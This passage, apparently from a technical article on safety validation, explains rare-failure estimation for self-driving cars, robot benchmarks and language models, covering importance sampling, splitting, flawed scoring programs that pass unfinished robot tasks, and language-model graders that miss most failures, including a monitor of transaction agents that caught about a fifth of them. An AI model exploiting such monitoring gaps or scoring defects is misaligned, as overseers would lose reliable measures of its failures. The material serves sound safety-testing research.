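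In one run, another car cut in sharply ahead of a car driven by Autoware, the software used in the group's other tests. Autoware braked to a complete stop, waited for the other car to leave and then pulled away very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. Nobody had scripted this sequence. Two independent adverse events that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 coincide on average once in a million runs. Making each event a hundred times more likely makes them coincide 10,000 times as often, and importance weights then correct the estimate for the increase.

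TeraSim can combine only the elements that its designers supply. They included construction zones, from partial lane closures to full blockages, but a simulator without standing water will never produce a flooded road. TeraSim's estimate of Autoware's crash rate, 4.16 per thousand miles, leaves out perception failures such as not recognising cones, as does the group's other estimate. The "unknown" events in TeraSim are unforeseen sequences of foreseen events, which are still a large and useful class.

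### Detecting unfamiliar conditions on the road

A car can also carry a monitor that compares sensor data with the data used in development and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The car might then slow down, ask a remote operator for help or stop. This is called out-of-domain detection. Its main difficulty is that unfamiliar conditions are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose 40 driving segments in a million are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary segments. Over a million segments, it catches 36 unfamiliar ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If the car stops at every alarm, the false alarms may cause more crashes than the monitor prevents, especially on a freeway.

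The 90% is also hard to establish. Developers can remove a known kind of case, such as flooded roads, from the training data and check whether the monitor flags it. They can test only the kinds they have thought of, so the result may not hold for others. The car must also respond safely to what it detects, since the Waymo that drove on through the flood had detected the water. After the construction-zone incidents, Waymo's remedy included having cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone and making more remote assistance available.

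Changes in the frequency of familiar situations are much easier to notice. If a fleet normally meets 100 sharp cut-ins a day, and cut-ins are independent, a day with 150 is five standard deviations above normal. The company can investigate long before any change shows up in crashes.

### Claims that allow for change

A tester who expects conditions to change can build the change into the safety claim. Let U_old be an upper bound on the failure probability in the old conditions. Suppose no familiar situation becomes more than M times as frequent, and at most a share s of future operation is of a new kind, where the failure probability is at most U_new. Then

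p_new ≤ M × U_old + s × U_new.

If 3 million old runs and 100,000 runs in the new conditions produce no failures, U_old is 1.2 in a million and U_new is 37 in a million. These bounds use about 3.7 instead of the 3 in the rule of three, because each needs 97.5% confidence for both to hold together with 95% confidence. If M is 3 and s is 1%, p_new is at most about 4 in a million. Without any tests in the new conditions, U_new is 1 and the bound on p_new is at least 1%, however many old runs there are.

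M and s are assumptions about the future that old data cannot confirm. Good-Turing helps with s only while cases keep coming from the same distribution, so Waymo could not have used it to predict what its cars would face when they moved onto freeways. A company can, however, lower s directly by restricting where and when its cars drive. As an interim remedy after the flood, Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. On 11 November, California imposed a broader restriction, barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had paused freeway driving across the country within a week.

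## What happens when there is no graded safety score to guide the search?

A tester may have a good simulator and a sound environment distribution, yet know only whether each run passed or failed. That is enough to define the failure probability p and to estimate it by crude Monte Carlo. The faster methods also require information about which passing runs came closest to failure, because they use it to choose where to search next.

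### What the score does during the search

Splitting uses the score to set its intermediate levels. A pass-or-fail score gives every passing run the same value, so failure is the only level left. The tester then has to use crude counting, which takes about 100 million runs if p is one in a million.

The other methods also depend on a graded score. The cross-entropy method moves its sampling distribution towards the lowest-scoring few per cent of runs, but with a pass-or-fail score, all runs tie until one fails, so those few per cent are a random selection. Neural bridge sampling follows the slope of the score, but a pass-or-fail score is flat everywhere except at the edge of the failure region, where it jumps. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) notes that most methods of estimating failure probabilities cannot handle models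 that return only success or failure.

Finding a first failure helps because the tester can then sample similar conditions more often. But it takes a million runs on average and reveals only one set of conditions in which the system fails.

### Flat stretches and jumps

A score with many possible values can still give little guidance. Suppose a car crashes only when a sensor fault hides a stopped truck. In all other runs it stops with the same comfortable margin, however close the sensor came to failing. The fault occurs in 1 run out of 100,000 and leads to a crash a tenth of the time, so p is again one in a million. Splitting has to find the faults by crude counting, which takes about 10 million runs for a typical error of 10%. That is still a tenth of the runs needed without the score. An engineer who knows the mechanism could do much better by adding the software's detection confidence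 for the truck to the score, if that confidence falls gradually before the fault.

A score that changes in jumps can also bias the estimate. Some versions of splitting keep the most dangerous 10% of runs at each stage and record a factor of 0.1. Suppose the score counts the safety barriers that are still working, with 5% of runs scoring 2 or less and 35% scoring 3 or less. The cut-off for the most dangerous 10% is 3, so the next stage samples from all conditions that score 3 or less. The correct factor is 0.35, so recording 0.1 makes the estimate too low by a factor of 3.5, and more runs do not correct the error.

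Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, explains that the usual estimator does not converge to the true probability when the score's distribution has jumps, and gives three unbiased corrected estimators. However, no correction can add intermediate levels that the score lacks. If the score drops straight from 3 to failure in 1 run out of 100,000, estimating the probability of that drop still requires crude counting.

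### A missed failure region

The most dangerous defect is a score that falls gradually before one kind of failure but not before another. For example, a tester might score each run by the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead and give every collision a score of zero. Side collisions then count as failures, but near misses from the side score as completely safe, so the search moves towards rear-end crashes.

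As in the earlier example with failures above 4 and below −3, the error bars do not show that a region is missing. Suppose now that a rear-end crash occurs above 4 and a side crash below −4, each with a probability of 3.2 × 10^−5. An importance sampler that follows the score to 4 and centres 10,000 runs there will give an estimate of half the true p, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.0 to 3.3 × 10^−5.

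This estimator is still unbiased. The sampler would land below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws, and that one run would have a weight of at least 26 billion, pushing the estimated "probability" above 2.6 million. Averaged over all possible experiments, such results make up for the missing half, but in practice no tester will see one. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem of extreme weights for two failure regions about equally far from ordinary conditions.

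*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes and fails about once in 50,000 runs. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but a single trained sampler tended to find only one side. Over ten repetitions, its estimates of the failure probability were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of just 2 percentage points. Because the estimates were so consistent, repeating the experiment would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. When two samplers were used, each specialised in one side, and the estimates were 4% too low on average.

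Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, found a similar error on an artificial problem with two important failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low.

A common precaution, called defensive sampling, is to draw some of the runs from P0 itself. If a tenth of the runs come from P0, no weight can exceed 10, so a hit in the missed region no longer produces an absurd estimate. But in the example above, 10,000 runs would have only about a 3% chance of including such a hit. Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling did not improve their estimates, probably in part because the runs from P0 never failed. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs from P0 without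 an unexpected failure show only that the missed regions have a total probability below about 0.3%.

### Right on average, wrong in most runs

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that a properly implemented version of splitting gives the right answer on average whatever score it uses. This holds for systems that evolve step by step with fresh randomness, provided the algorithm handles ties correctly. A poor score can still increase the variance enormously, so an unbiased estimate can be misleading.

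In one demonstration of how the score affects the search, a simulated particle had to cross from one valley to another by an upper or a lower route. When the score was the particle's distance from its starting point, the successful runs of the algorithm split about evenly between the two routes. When the score was its horizontal position, nearly all of them used the lower route. At the middle of three temperatures, only about 1 in 2,000 used the upper route alone, but their estimates averaged 1.0 × 10^−6, about 10,000 times those from the lower route.

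These few repetitions accounted for roughly four-fifths of the overall average. A tester who repeated the algorithm 100 times would have a 95% chance of seeing none of them. The average would then be about 0.9 × 10^−10, less than a third of the 3.2 × 10^−10 obtained with the better score. The confidence interval would also be too narrow, because it is based on the scatter among repetitions that all missed the same route. Specialists call this problem apparent bias.

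A misleading score can lead the search away from the most likely failures. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) uses an artificial problem with two random inputs, where the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. Nearly all of the failure probability, 3.2 × 10^−5, comes from the first input. But under ordinary conditions the score changes faster with the second, so splitting usually moves toward failures caused by the second input.

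In 77 of 100 repetitions, splitting missed the main region. The region it found has a probability of only 2.9 × 10^−7, so an accurate estimate of that region alone is about 110 times too low. The average over all 100 repetitions was 2.4 × 10^−5, which is reasonably close to the true value, but hardly any single repetition came close. For the average to be that high, the 23 repetitions that found the main region must have averaged about 10^−4, or three times the true value.

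Their repair divides the space of conditions into parts whenever the runs at a level form separate groups, then continues splitting within each part. This can keep a group with middling scores in the search long enough to reach a failure region that ordinary splitting would have abandoned. The method beat ordinary splitting over a wide range of settings, but it cannot continue the search in a part of the space that no run has reached.

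Bréhier and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from different scores, since they should agree in the long run. In their hardest case, the intervals from three scores did not overlap after 6 million repetitions, which showed that the estimates were not yet reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that estimates are reliable, because all the scores may miss the same region. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) argues that enough runs will solve any given problem of this kind, but that someone can always construct a harder one.

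### MountainCar and the racing cars

A graded score may also fail to help when the failure region has an awkward shape. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Other researchers had proved that a neural-network controller earns a reward above 90 whenever the car starts at rest within a certain range of positions. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, which the proof did not cover, and the controller earned 90 or less in about 1.6 × 10^−5 of runs.

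The table gives each method's relative mean-square error over ten repetitions on MountainCar and the two racing networks. For the racing networks, the error includes only the variance.

| Method | MountainCar | First racing network | Second racing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Splitting | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Bridge sampling without the neural network | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
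| Bridge sampling with the neural network | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On MountainCar, splitting had a typical error of about 74% of the true value, compared with 49% for crude Monte Carlo. The failure region is thin and sharply curved, so a small random change to a failing run often moves it out of the region. The sampler rejects such changes, so the copied runs stay nearly identical.

However, crude Monte Carlo's good result was probably due to chance. Sinha and colleagues allowed each method at most 100,000 runs, and with that limit the formula gives crude Monte Carlo a relative variance of at least 0.62. Splitting's relative variance of 0.54 is close to that, so it is safer to conclude that splitting did not help than that it did harm.

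The simulator in the racing test draws images for the driving network, so it does not readily provide the slope of the score. Sinha and colleagues instead took the slope from a surrogate model, a cheap approximation of the simulator that predicts the reward from the 24 numbers describing the track. Using this slope made little difference without the neural network that reshapes each stage's distribution, but the full method reduced the variance to between an eighth and a fifth of the crude estimate's variance. If the sampler checks each proposed step against the real simulator, a wrong slope wastes runs but does not bias the estimate. However, a surrogate fitted to a flat score is also flat, so it cannot guide the search until some runs have scored differently.

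### Learning where failures lie

The best guide would be the chance that a run will end in failure, given its current state. Corso and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate this chance for the pendulum and used it to choose the pushes. Ideally, the sampler chooses each push with probability

(ordinary probability of the push) × (chance of failure after it) / (chance of failure before it).

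For example, suppose a strong push occurs 1% of the time and leads to failure 1 time in 10, while a weak push leads to failure 1 time in 100,000. The chance of failure before the push is about 1 in 1,000, and the ideal sampler samples the strong push 99% of the time.

The chance of failure is hard to learn accurately. With two samplers and 50,000 runs, this method had an average error of 30%, against 25% for the cross-entropy method. A variant that adjusted the samplers directly, without predicting the chance of failure, had an average error of 10%. All these methods still used a graded score to raise the threshold during training. They also needed the right number of samplers, and early trials of both new methods failed when each step involved many random quantities. Industry practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use splitting-like methods to test driving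 systems, but they also struggle with scenarios that have many variables.

Diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, can represent more complicated sets of failures than a few bell curves can. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained such models to produce sequences of sensor errors that make a simulated car collide at a crossroads. Each round of training used the runs in which the two cars came closest, so this method also needs a graded score.

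When the other car came from the south, ordinary sensor noise caused 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, or 1.45 per million. The diffusion model's sensor errors caused a collision in 21% of runs, while those from the cross-entropy method caused none. When the car came from the other three directions, only 0.5 to 1.6% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues found that the generated failures covered 80 to 90% of the range of real failures when the car came from the north or south, 78% when it came from the east and only 43% when it came from the west.

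Even with full coverage, the share of generated runs that fail would not equal the failure probability. Importance sampling also needs the density of each generated run to weight it, and this density takes a lot of computation to obtain from a diffusion model. It is easier to compute with normalizing flows because the function they learn is reversible. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several flows at once and penalise overlap so that the flows spread out over different failure regions. Their method improves on choosing one, two or four samplers by hand because it can start without any known failures and without knowing the number of regions. It still relies on a graded score to guide the flows to failures, and it does not guarantee that they will find every region.

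### Settling for an upper bound

If the simulator returns only pass or fail, the tester has to assume something about how nearby conditions behave. The 2022 method for success-or-failure models predicts outcomes in untested conditions from existing results, then chooses each new run to classify as much additional probability as possible. Arief and colleagues get a guaranteed bound from a stronger assumption, that making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe. Under this assumption, if a run ends safely, every milder situation is safe too.

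This makes each safe run far more informative. Suppose only the car's speed and how hard the vehicle ahead brakes matter. The tester runs one simulation with each set to a level that ordinary traffic exceeds in only 1 of 1,000 runs, and the car stops in time. Any failure must then involve a higher speed or harder braking, so the failure probability p is at most 2 in 1,000. By the rule of three, random testing would need 1,500 runs without a failure to support the same bound, and then only with 95% confidence.

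With more variables, a single run that is extreme in all of them will probably fail, so the tester needs many safe runs close to the edge of the failure region. The tester treats everything these runs do not prove safe as a possible failure. The boundary of the resulting region has many corners, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and adjust it until it labels safe only what the runs have proved safe. An optimisation program then finds the most likely point in each part of the remaining region, and the sampler draws from around all of these points. The program searches the network's boundary, so it does not need a safety score to guide it to each part.

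They tested this on a simulated car following a human driver who changed speed at random 15 times in a minute. The jagged boundary required 5,644 sampling centres, compared with 42 for the smoother one. For one setting of the car's brakes, about 1,000 runs were enough to calculate the bound with a sampling error of about 1% and check it against a target of one crash in 100 million runs. Crude counting would need 300 million runs without a crash to support that target. The sampling error does not include the gap between the bound and the true crash probability. In a simpler test, where failure meant a ten-step random walk crossing a high limit, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

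The guarantee depends entirely on the condition about more extreme situations. In the driving test, Arief and colleagues supported it with plots of sampled crashes that varied two of the first five speed changes at a time. The car also followed a simple formula for keeping its distance, which makes the condition plausible. It is much less plausible for a car that relies on a camera and a neural network, which might detect a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 40 but miss them at 30. The method would then wrongly count the run at 30 metres as safe because the run at 20 was safe, and the supposed upper bound could be below the true failure probability.

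## What happens when the score measures the wrong thing or is misread?

A safety score can fall gradually towards failure and guide the search well but still give the wrong failure probability. This can happen because the score doesn't track the harm people want to prevent, or because the sensor or grader that produces it makes mistakes, and more runs won't correct either problem.

### Safe runs that score badly

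Driving researchers often score a run by its shortest time to collision, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. Another common score is the minimum distance between the car and anything else during the run. The brake threat number is the braking a car needs to avoid a crash divided by the hardest braking it can manage, so above 1 the brakes alone cannot prevent the crash. The table gives these scores for a car that can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. None of the runs ends in a crash.

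| Run | Shortest time to collision | Minimum distance | Highest brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes from 20 m/s at a steady 3 m/s² and stops 1 metre behind a parked lorry | 0.8 seconds | 1 metre | 0.37 |
| Follows 5 metres behind another car, both at 30 m/s | no collision predicted | 5 metres | 0 |
| Runs a red light and crosses another car's path 0.75 seconds behind it, both at 20 m/s | no collision predicted | about 10 metres | 0 |

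The stop behind the lorry ranks as the most dangerous run on all three scores, although the car was under control throughout. If the car in front had braked hard, the tailgating car would have hit it even with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, because the tailgating car travels 6 metres in that time. The car at the red light missed a serious collision by less than a second. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised junctions, notes that time to collision has both faults. It can raise false alarms when a driver is already taking evasive action, and it can miss hazards that the vehicles' current motion does not yet reveal.

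Other measures detect these cases. Time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, is 0.17 seconds for the tailgater. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a point and another reaching it, is 0.75 seconds at the red light. But a tester who combines several measures into one score has to decide what headway is as dangerous as a given brake threat number, and a poor choice will distort the estimate.

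### How well near misses predict crashes

Testers can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, but Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of near-miss measure significantly changed the conclusions they drew from the data. In a later thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022), the best results came from measures of how close a car came to the point where a crash is unavoidable, such as the brake threat number. Measures of how close it came to the crash itself, such as time to collision, did worse.

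A likely reason is that situations with the same time to collision can require very different braking. A car closing at 2 metres per second on an obstacle 2 metres away has one second left and needs to brake at only 1 metre per second squared. A car closing at 20 metres per second from 20 metres away also has one second left, but it needs to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most brakes can deliver. The brake threat number is 0.13 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

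*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) checked the brake threat number against crash statistics. The data came from 250,000 kilometres of collision-free driving by human test drivers, mostly in Germany and Sweden. The project report, *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), gives the detailed results. The fitted tail gave one rear-end collision per 5.7 million kilometres, close to the figure from crash statistics. The analysis also showed with 95% confidence that collisions were at least 830,000 kilometres apart on average. By the rule of three, the absence of collisions alone would show only 83,000 kilometres, so using the near misses raised the lower bound about tenfold.

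However, the estimate depended heavily on where the tail was taken to begin. Fitting the curve to brake threat numbers above 0.206 gave one collision every 1.5 million kilometres. A cutoff of 0.26 gave the estimate of 5.7 million, and a cutoff of 0.351 gave more than 10 billion. All three cutoffs were plausible by the usual check, which looks for a range of cutoffs over which the fitted parameters stay stable. The researchers took the middle estimate's closeness to crash statistics as a sign that it was realistic, but nobody has such statistics for a new automated car.

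They suggest that the most extreme values bunched together because trained drivers have a limit to how hard they are comfortable braking. An automated car may have a different limit or none. They also warn that the method misses causes that do not show up in the threat measure, such as a control unit failure.

The definition of the score can also change the result for the same runs. In Åsljung's simulations of cars cutting in, the usual brake threat number was calculated as if each vehicle would keep its current acceleration. A version calculated afterwards from what the vehicles actually did gave only a quarter as many failures. The choice mattered less for guiding a splitting search, because splitting uses only the order of the scores, whereas extreme value theory also uses the distances between them.

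Newer studies have made the extrapolation easier but have not settled which measure to use. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars and chose the cutoff by optimising several criteria at once. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and co-authors estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, using a two-dimensional time to collision calculated from automated vehicles' sensor data. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review ways to shorten road testing in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They call extreme value analysis very promising but find no published criteria for choosing the most suitable measure.

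How good the measure has to be depends on its use. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests hard braking as an indicator of dangerous stretches of road. It describes a view that a substitute for crash data is valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crash data would. By that standard, a measure that only ranks dangers correctly is good enough to decide which road to repair first, but not to show that p is below one in a million.

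### Robots that pass without finishing

Robot tests have the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a factory robot has to push a part into a socket so that it stays in place, but the test checks only whether the part is deep enough, which is easy to measure. The robot passes while its gripper is still holding the part, even if the part would fall out as soon as the gripper opened.

Better tests add conditions for success. In *Video2World* (2026), a task with three tubes requires each to be 4.5 centimetres deep and within 30 degrees of the correct angle, and the robot must then return to its starting position. *RobotWorld* (2026) notes that an object's position inside a container does not establish physical contact, and checks support, release and speed to distinguish a finished placement from an object still in the gripper. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory,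 lists excessive contact force and delayed damage among the problems that even a completed task can conceal.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for such mistakes in the programs that score three widely used sets of simulated robot tasks. A language model read each task's instructions and scoring code, proposed situations where the score might not match the instructions, and staged them in the simulator. In one task, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The program reported success while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand, because it checked that the gripper had received the command to open but not that it had released the mouse.

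The audit found 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks. Forty caused unfinished tasks to pass, and 21 caused completed tasks to fail. When Song and colleagues repaired the programs and rescored the same runs, up to 9.1% of a robot policy's results changed. The policies kept their rankings, but their failure rates changed considerably. LingBot-VA's, for example, rose from 6.9% to 10.0%. Measuring a real failure rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a far more accurate test than any of these.

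### A grader with a few false alarms

Even when the definition of failure is right, testers must identify which runs failed. They cannot watch ten million runs, so they use an automatic grader. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe runs. The expected results for ten million runs are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
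|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

The grader reports a failure rate of about 1.0 × 10^−3, which is a hundred times too high, and fewer than 1% of its flags are real failures. It also makes improvements hard to detect. If engineers cut the true failure rate by a factor of ten, the expected number of flags would fall by only 81, from 10,090 to 10,009, which is less than the chance variation of about 100 from one test to the next.

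### Correcting the reported rate

If the tester knows how often the grader errs, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let s be the share of failures that the grader catches and e the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r combines the failures it catches with its false alarms:

r = s × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (s − e) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (r − e) / (s − e).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. With the exact numbers from the example, the correction gives the correct rate of (0.00100899 − 0.001)/0.899, or 1 in 100,000.

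In practice, the tester has to estimate s and e from runs that people have labelled. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 for s raises the estimate of p by only an eighth, but the estimate is extremely sensitive to e. If the tester puts e at 0.00099 instead of 0.001, the estimate of p doubles to 2.1 × 10^−5, and at 0.00101 it is negative.

For an error of about 10% in p, the tester needs to know e to within about one in a million. With n labelled safe runs, the typical error in e is √(e/n), so

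n ≈ 0.001 / (0.000001)² = 1 billion.

This correction needs a billion labelled runs, but labelling 10 million random runs would give p to within 10% without the grader, by the rule for crude counting. In general, the correction takes about e/p times as many labels as counting by hand, so it saves work only if the grader's false-alarm rate, e, is lower than the failure rate, p.

The grader probably raises most of its false alarms in confusing situations. A tester who tried to avoid the labelling by running a billion situations that are safe by design, such as driving on an empty road, would therefore probably miss most of them.

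### Recent work on language-model graders

Several recent papers apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for error in s and e, and shows how to divide the labelling effort to narrow the interval. For a rare failure, nearly all the effort would have to go into labelling safe runs.

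*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − e is small, meaning the grader barely distinguishes failures from safe runs. In the example above, the correction is unstable because failures are so rare, even though s − e is 0.899, close to its maximum of 1.

The method works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The grader's error rates came from 164 labelled pairs of comments, on which it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. Those 3 errors imply a false-alarm rate between about 0.7% and 9%. That range is tolerable for estimating a share of 30% but useless for estimating one of 0.1%.

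*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines prediction-powered inference, the method behind SureSim, with the grader's flags in place of simulated results. People label a random sample of runs to correct the flag rate, so a bad grader cannot bias the estimate. But when failures are rare, the fraction of labeling saved is limited, as it is with a simulator. It is at most about the share of failures the grader catches times the share of its flags that are real. Here that is 0.9 × 0.009, or 0.8%, so the tester would still need to label about 9.9 million runs.

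Reusing a grader's measured error rates for a new model assumes that the grader errs equally often on both models. This is doubtful after a safety update, which may remove the obvious failures and leave the subtle ones. If the grader catches only 45% of the new model's failures instead of 90%, correcting with the old figure will give half the true failure rate.

### People check the flags

A better use of people's time is to have them look where the grader has found something. In a two-stage review, the grader sorts all the runs, and people then check the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. The estimate is

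p̂ = (share of runs flagged) × (share of checked flags that are real) + (share not flagged) × (share of checked unflagged runs that are failures).

In the example, people check 10,090 flags and find the 90 real failures. This measures the caught part of the failure rate, 0.9 × 10^−5, to within about 10%. The false-alarm rate now affects only how much time people spend checking.

The Swedish driving study used the first half of this procedure. Its sensors sometimes registered threats that did not exist, so the researchers checked the 1,400 most extreme of about 130,000 brake threat values against video and sensor recordings and removed the false ones. Sensor errors could otherwise have distorted the data that the extrapolation depends on most. The check could not find real threats that the sensors had missed altogether, because those would not have been among the 1,400.

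### Missed failures

The ten failures that the grader missed are among almost ten million unflagged runs. If people check 10,000 of these at random, there is a 99% chance that they find no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 missed failures per 10,000 runs, which is 30 times the true failure probability. If they find one, it counts as about 1,000 missed failures, and the estimated failure probability is 11 times the true value. People would have to check about 330,000 unflagged runs and find no failures to show that missed failures are no more common than caught ones.

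Reviewers' mistakes also matter more among unflagged runs than among flagged ones. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 safe runs as failures, they will report about ten failures in a sample of 10,000 unflagged runs even if every run was safe, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. A second person should check every apparent failure in the unflagged sample.

Lowering the grader's threshold for flagging a run reduces the number of missed failures. Suppose that a lower threshold raises the share of failures caught from 90% to 99%, but also raises the false alarm rate to 1 in 100. People then have to check about 100,000 flags, ten times as many as before. If the grader rates how likely each run is to be a failure, people can also check borderline runs more often than clearly safe ones and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling. Neither method helps with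 a failure that the grader rates as clearly safe.

Comparing two graders' results can help estimate the total number of failures, including those both missed. Suppose the first grader catches 90 failures, the second catches 80, and 72 are caught by both. The second has caught 80% of the failures found by the first. If it also catches 80% of all failures, there are 100 in total. But this estimate is reliable only if the graders miss failures independently. If there are another 50 failures that neither can recognise, the calculation still gives 100, although the true number is 150. Two language models with similar training may well miss the same failures.

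Song and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their audit. People confirmed every defect on the final list, and a random sample of 50 candidates that the automatic reviewer had rejected contained no real defects. The reviewer had rejected about 120 candidates in total, so up to about five real defects could remain among them. Nobody knows how many defects the language model failed to propose.

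*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model grader that monitored agents carrying out transactions for customers. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The paper concludes that when such a grader reports no failures, its report puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent data from people. Planting known failures among the runs can expose a grader this weak with little effort, but it measures only how well the grader catches the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

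### Where to draw the line

Even if the score is valid and the grader makes no mistakes, somebody has to choose the threshold γ that separates a failure from a safe run and decide how low the failure probability must be. Data can show how often a car comes within half a second of a crash, but not whether that should count as a failure.

Betschinske and colleagues list several principles that the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 allows for setting an acceptable level of risk. One is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible. Another requires the new system to be at least as good as comparable existing ones, and a third, called positive risk balance, requires it to prevent more harm than it causes. A system can meet one of these principles and fail another. For example, an automatic braking system that prevents 100 injuries a year and causes 20 has a positive risk balance, but it would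 fail a comparison with an older system that prevents 90 and causes 5.

In the standard's example, a system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. As Betschinske and colleagues note, this limit is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not lead to a collision. It is also lenient, because it does not count the rear-end collisions that the system fails to prevent.

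Weighing different harms against each other involves the same kind of choice. Suppose one version of a car causes 1 death and 400 minor injuries per billion miles, and another causes 2 deaths and 100 minor injuries. The first is safer if a death counts for more than 300 minor injuries. A single score has such a weight built in, whether or not its designers considered it. Reporting deaths and injuries separately leaves the choice of weight to the people accountable for it.

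The tester can report the failure probability at every value of the threshold γ instead of choosing one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Shortest time to collision below | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Car B looks twice as safe at a threshold of one second but ten times as dangerous at a tenth of a second. It may keep a good distance in ordinary traffic but react badly in emergencies. A report with only one threshold would not show this reversal, and readers could not work out the results for other thresholds themselves.

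The curve takes little extra work to produce. With crude Monte Carlo, the tester counts the same runs again at each threshold, and splitting already estimates the probability of each level on the way to failure. A bend in the curve can also be a reason not to extrapolate. In the Swedish data, values above a brake threat number of about 0.4 departed from the fitted line, which suggested that moderate and extreme events came from different distributions.

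A full curve does not fix a score that ignores the red-light runner, because that run looks safe at every threshold. It also lets a developer emphasise the threshold at which its own car does best. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the approval threshold before the tests begin and still requiring the developer to publish the full curve.

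## Do the three assumptions hold for a language model before release?

A developer can run a finished language model before releasing it, so the developer only has to simulate the model's surroundings. The environment distribution covers the requests users will send and the results that tools such as a web browser will return. The simulator stands in for those users and tools. The safety score is usually a language-model grader's verdict on each of the model's responses.

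People write or select the prompts in traditional safety tests to be difficult, not to match the environment distribution. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test consists of user requests that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in 15.9% of its responses on this test and 0.038% of its responses to ChatGPT users. The test rate was about 420 times the real rate for GPT-5.1 and about 120 times for the next release, GPT-5.2, so a tester cannot estimate real rates by dividing test rates by a constant.

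### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead took the environment distribution from records of real use, in a method they call deployment simulation. They drew user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and deleted everything after each message. The new model then wrote the next response, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses flagged for each kind is the forecast of how common it will be after release.

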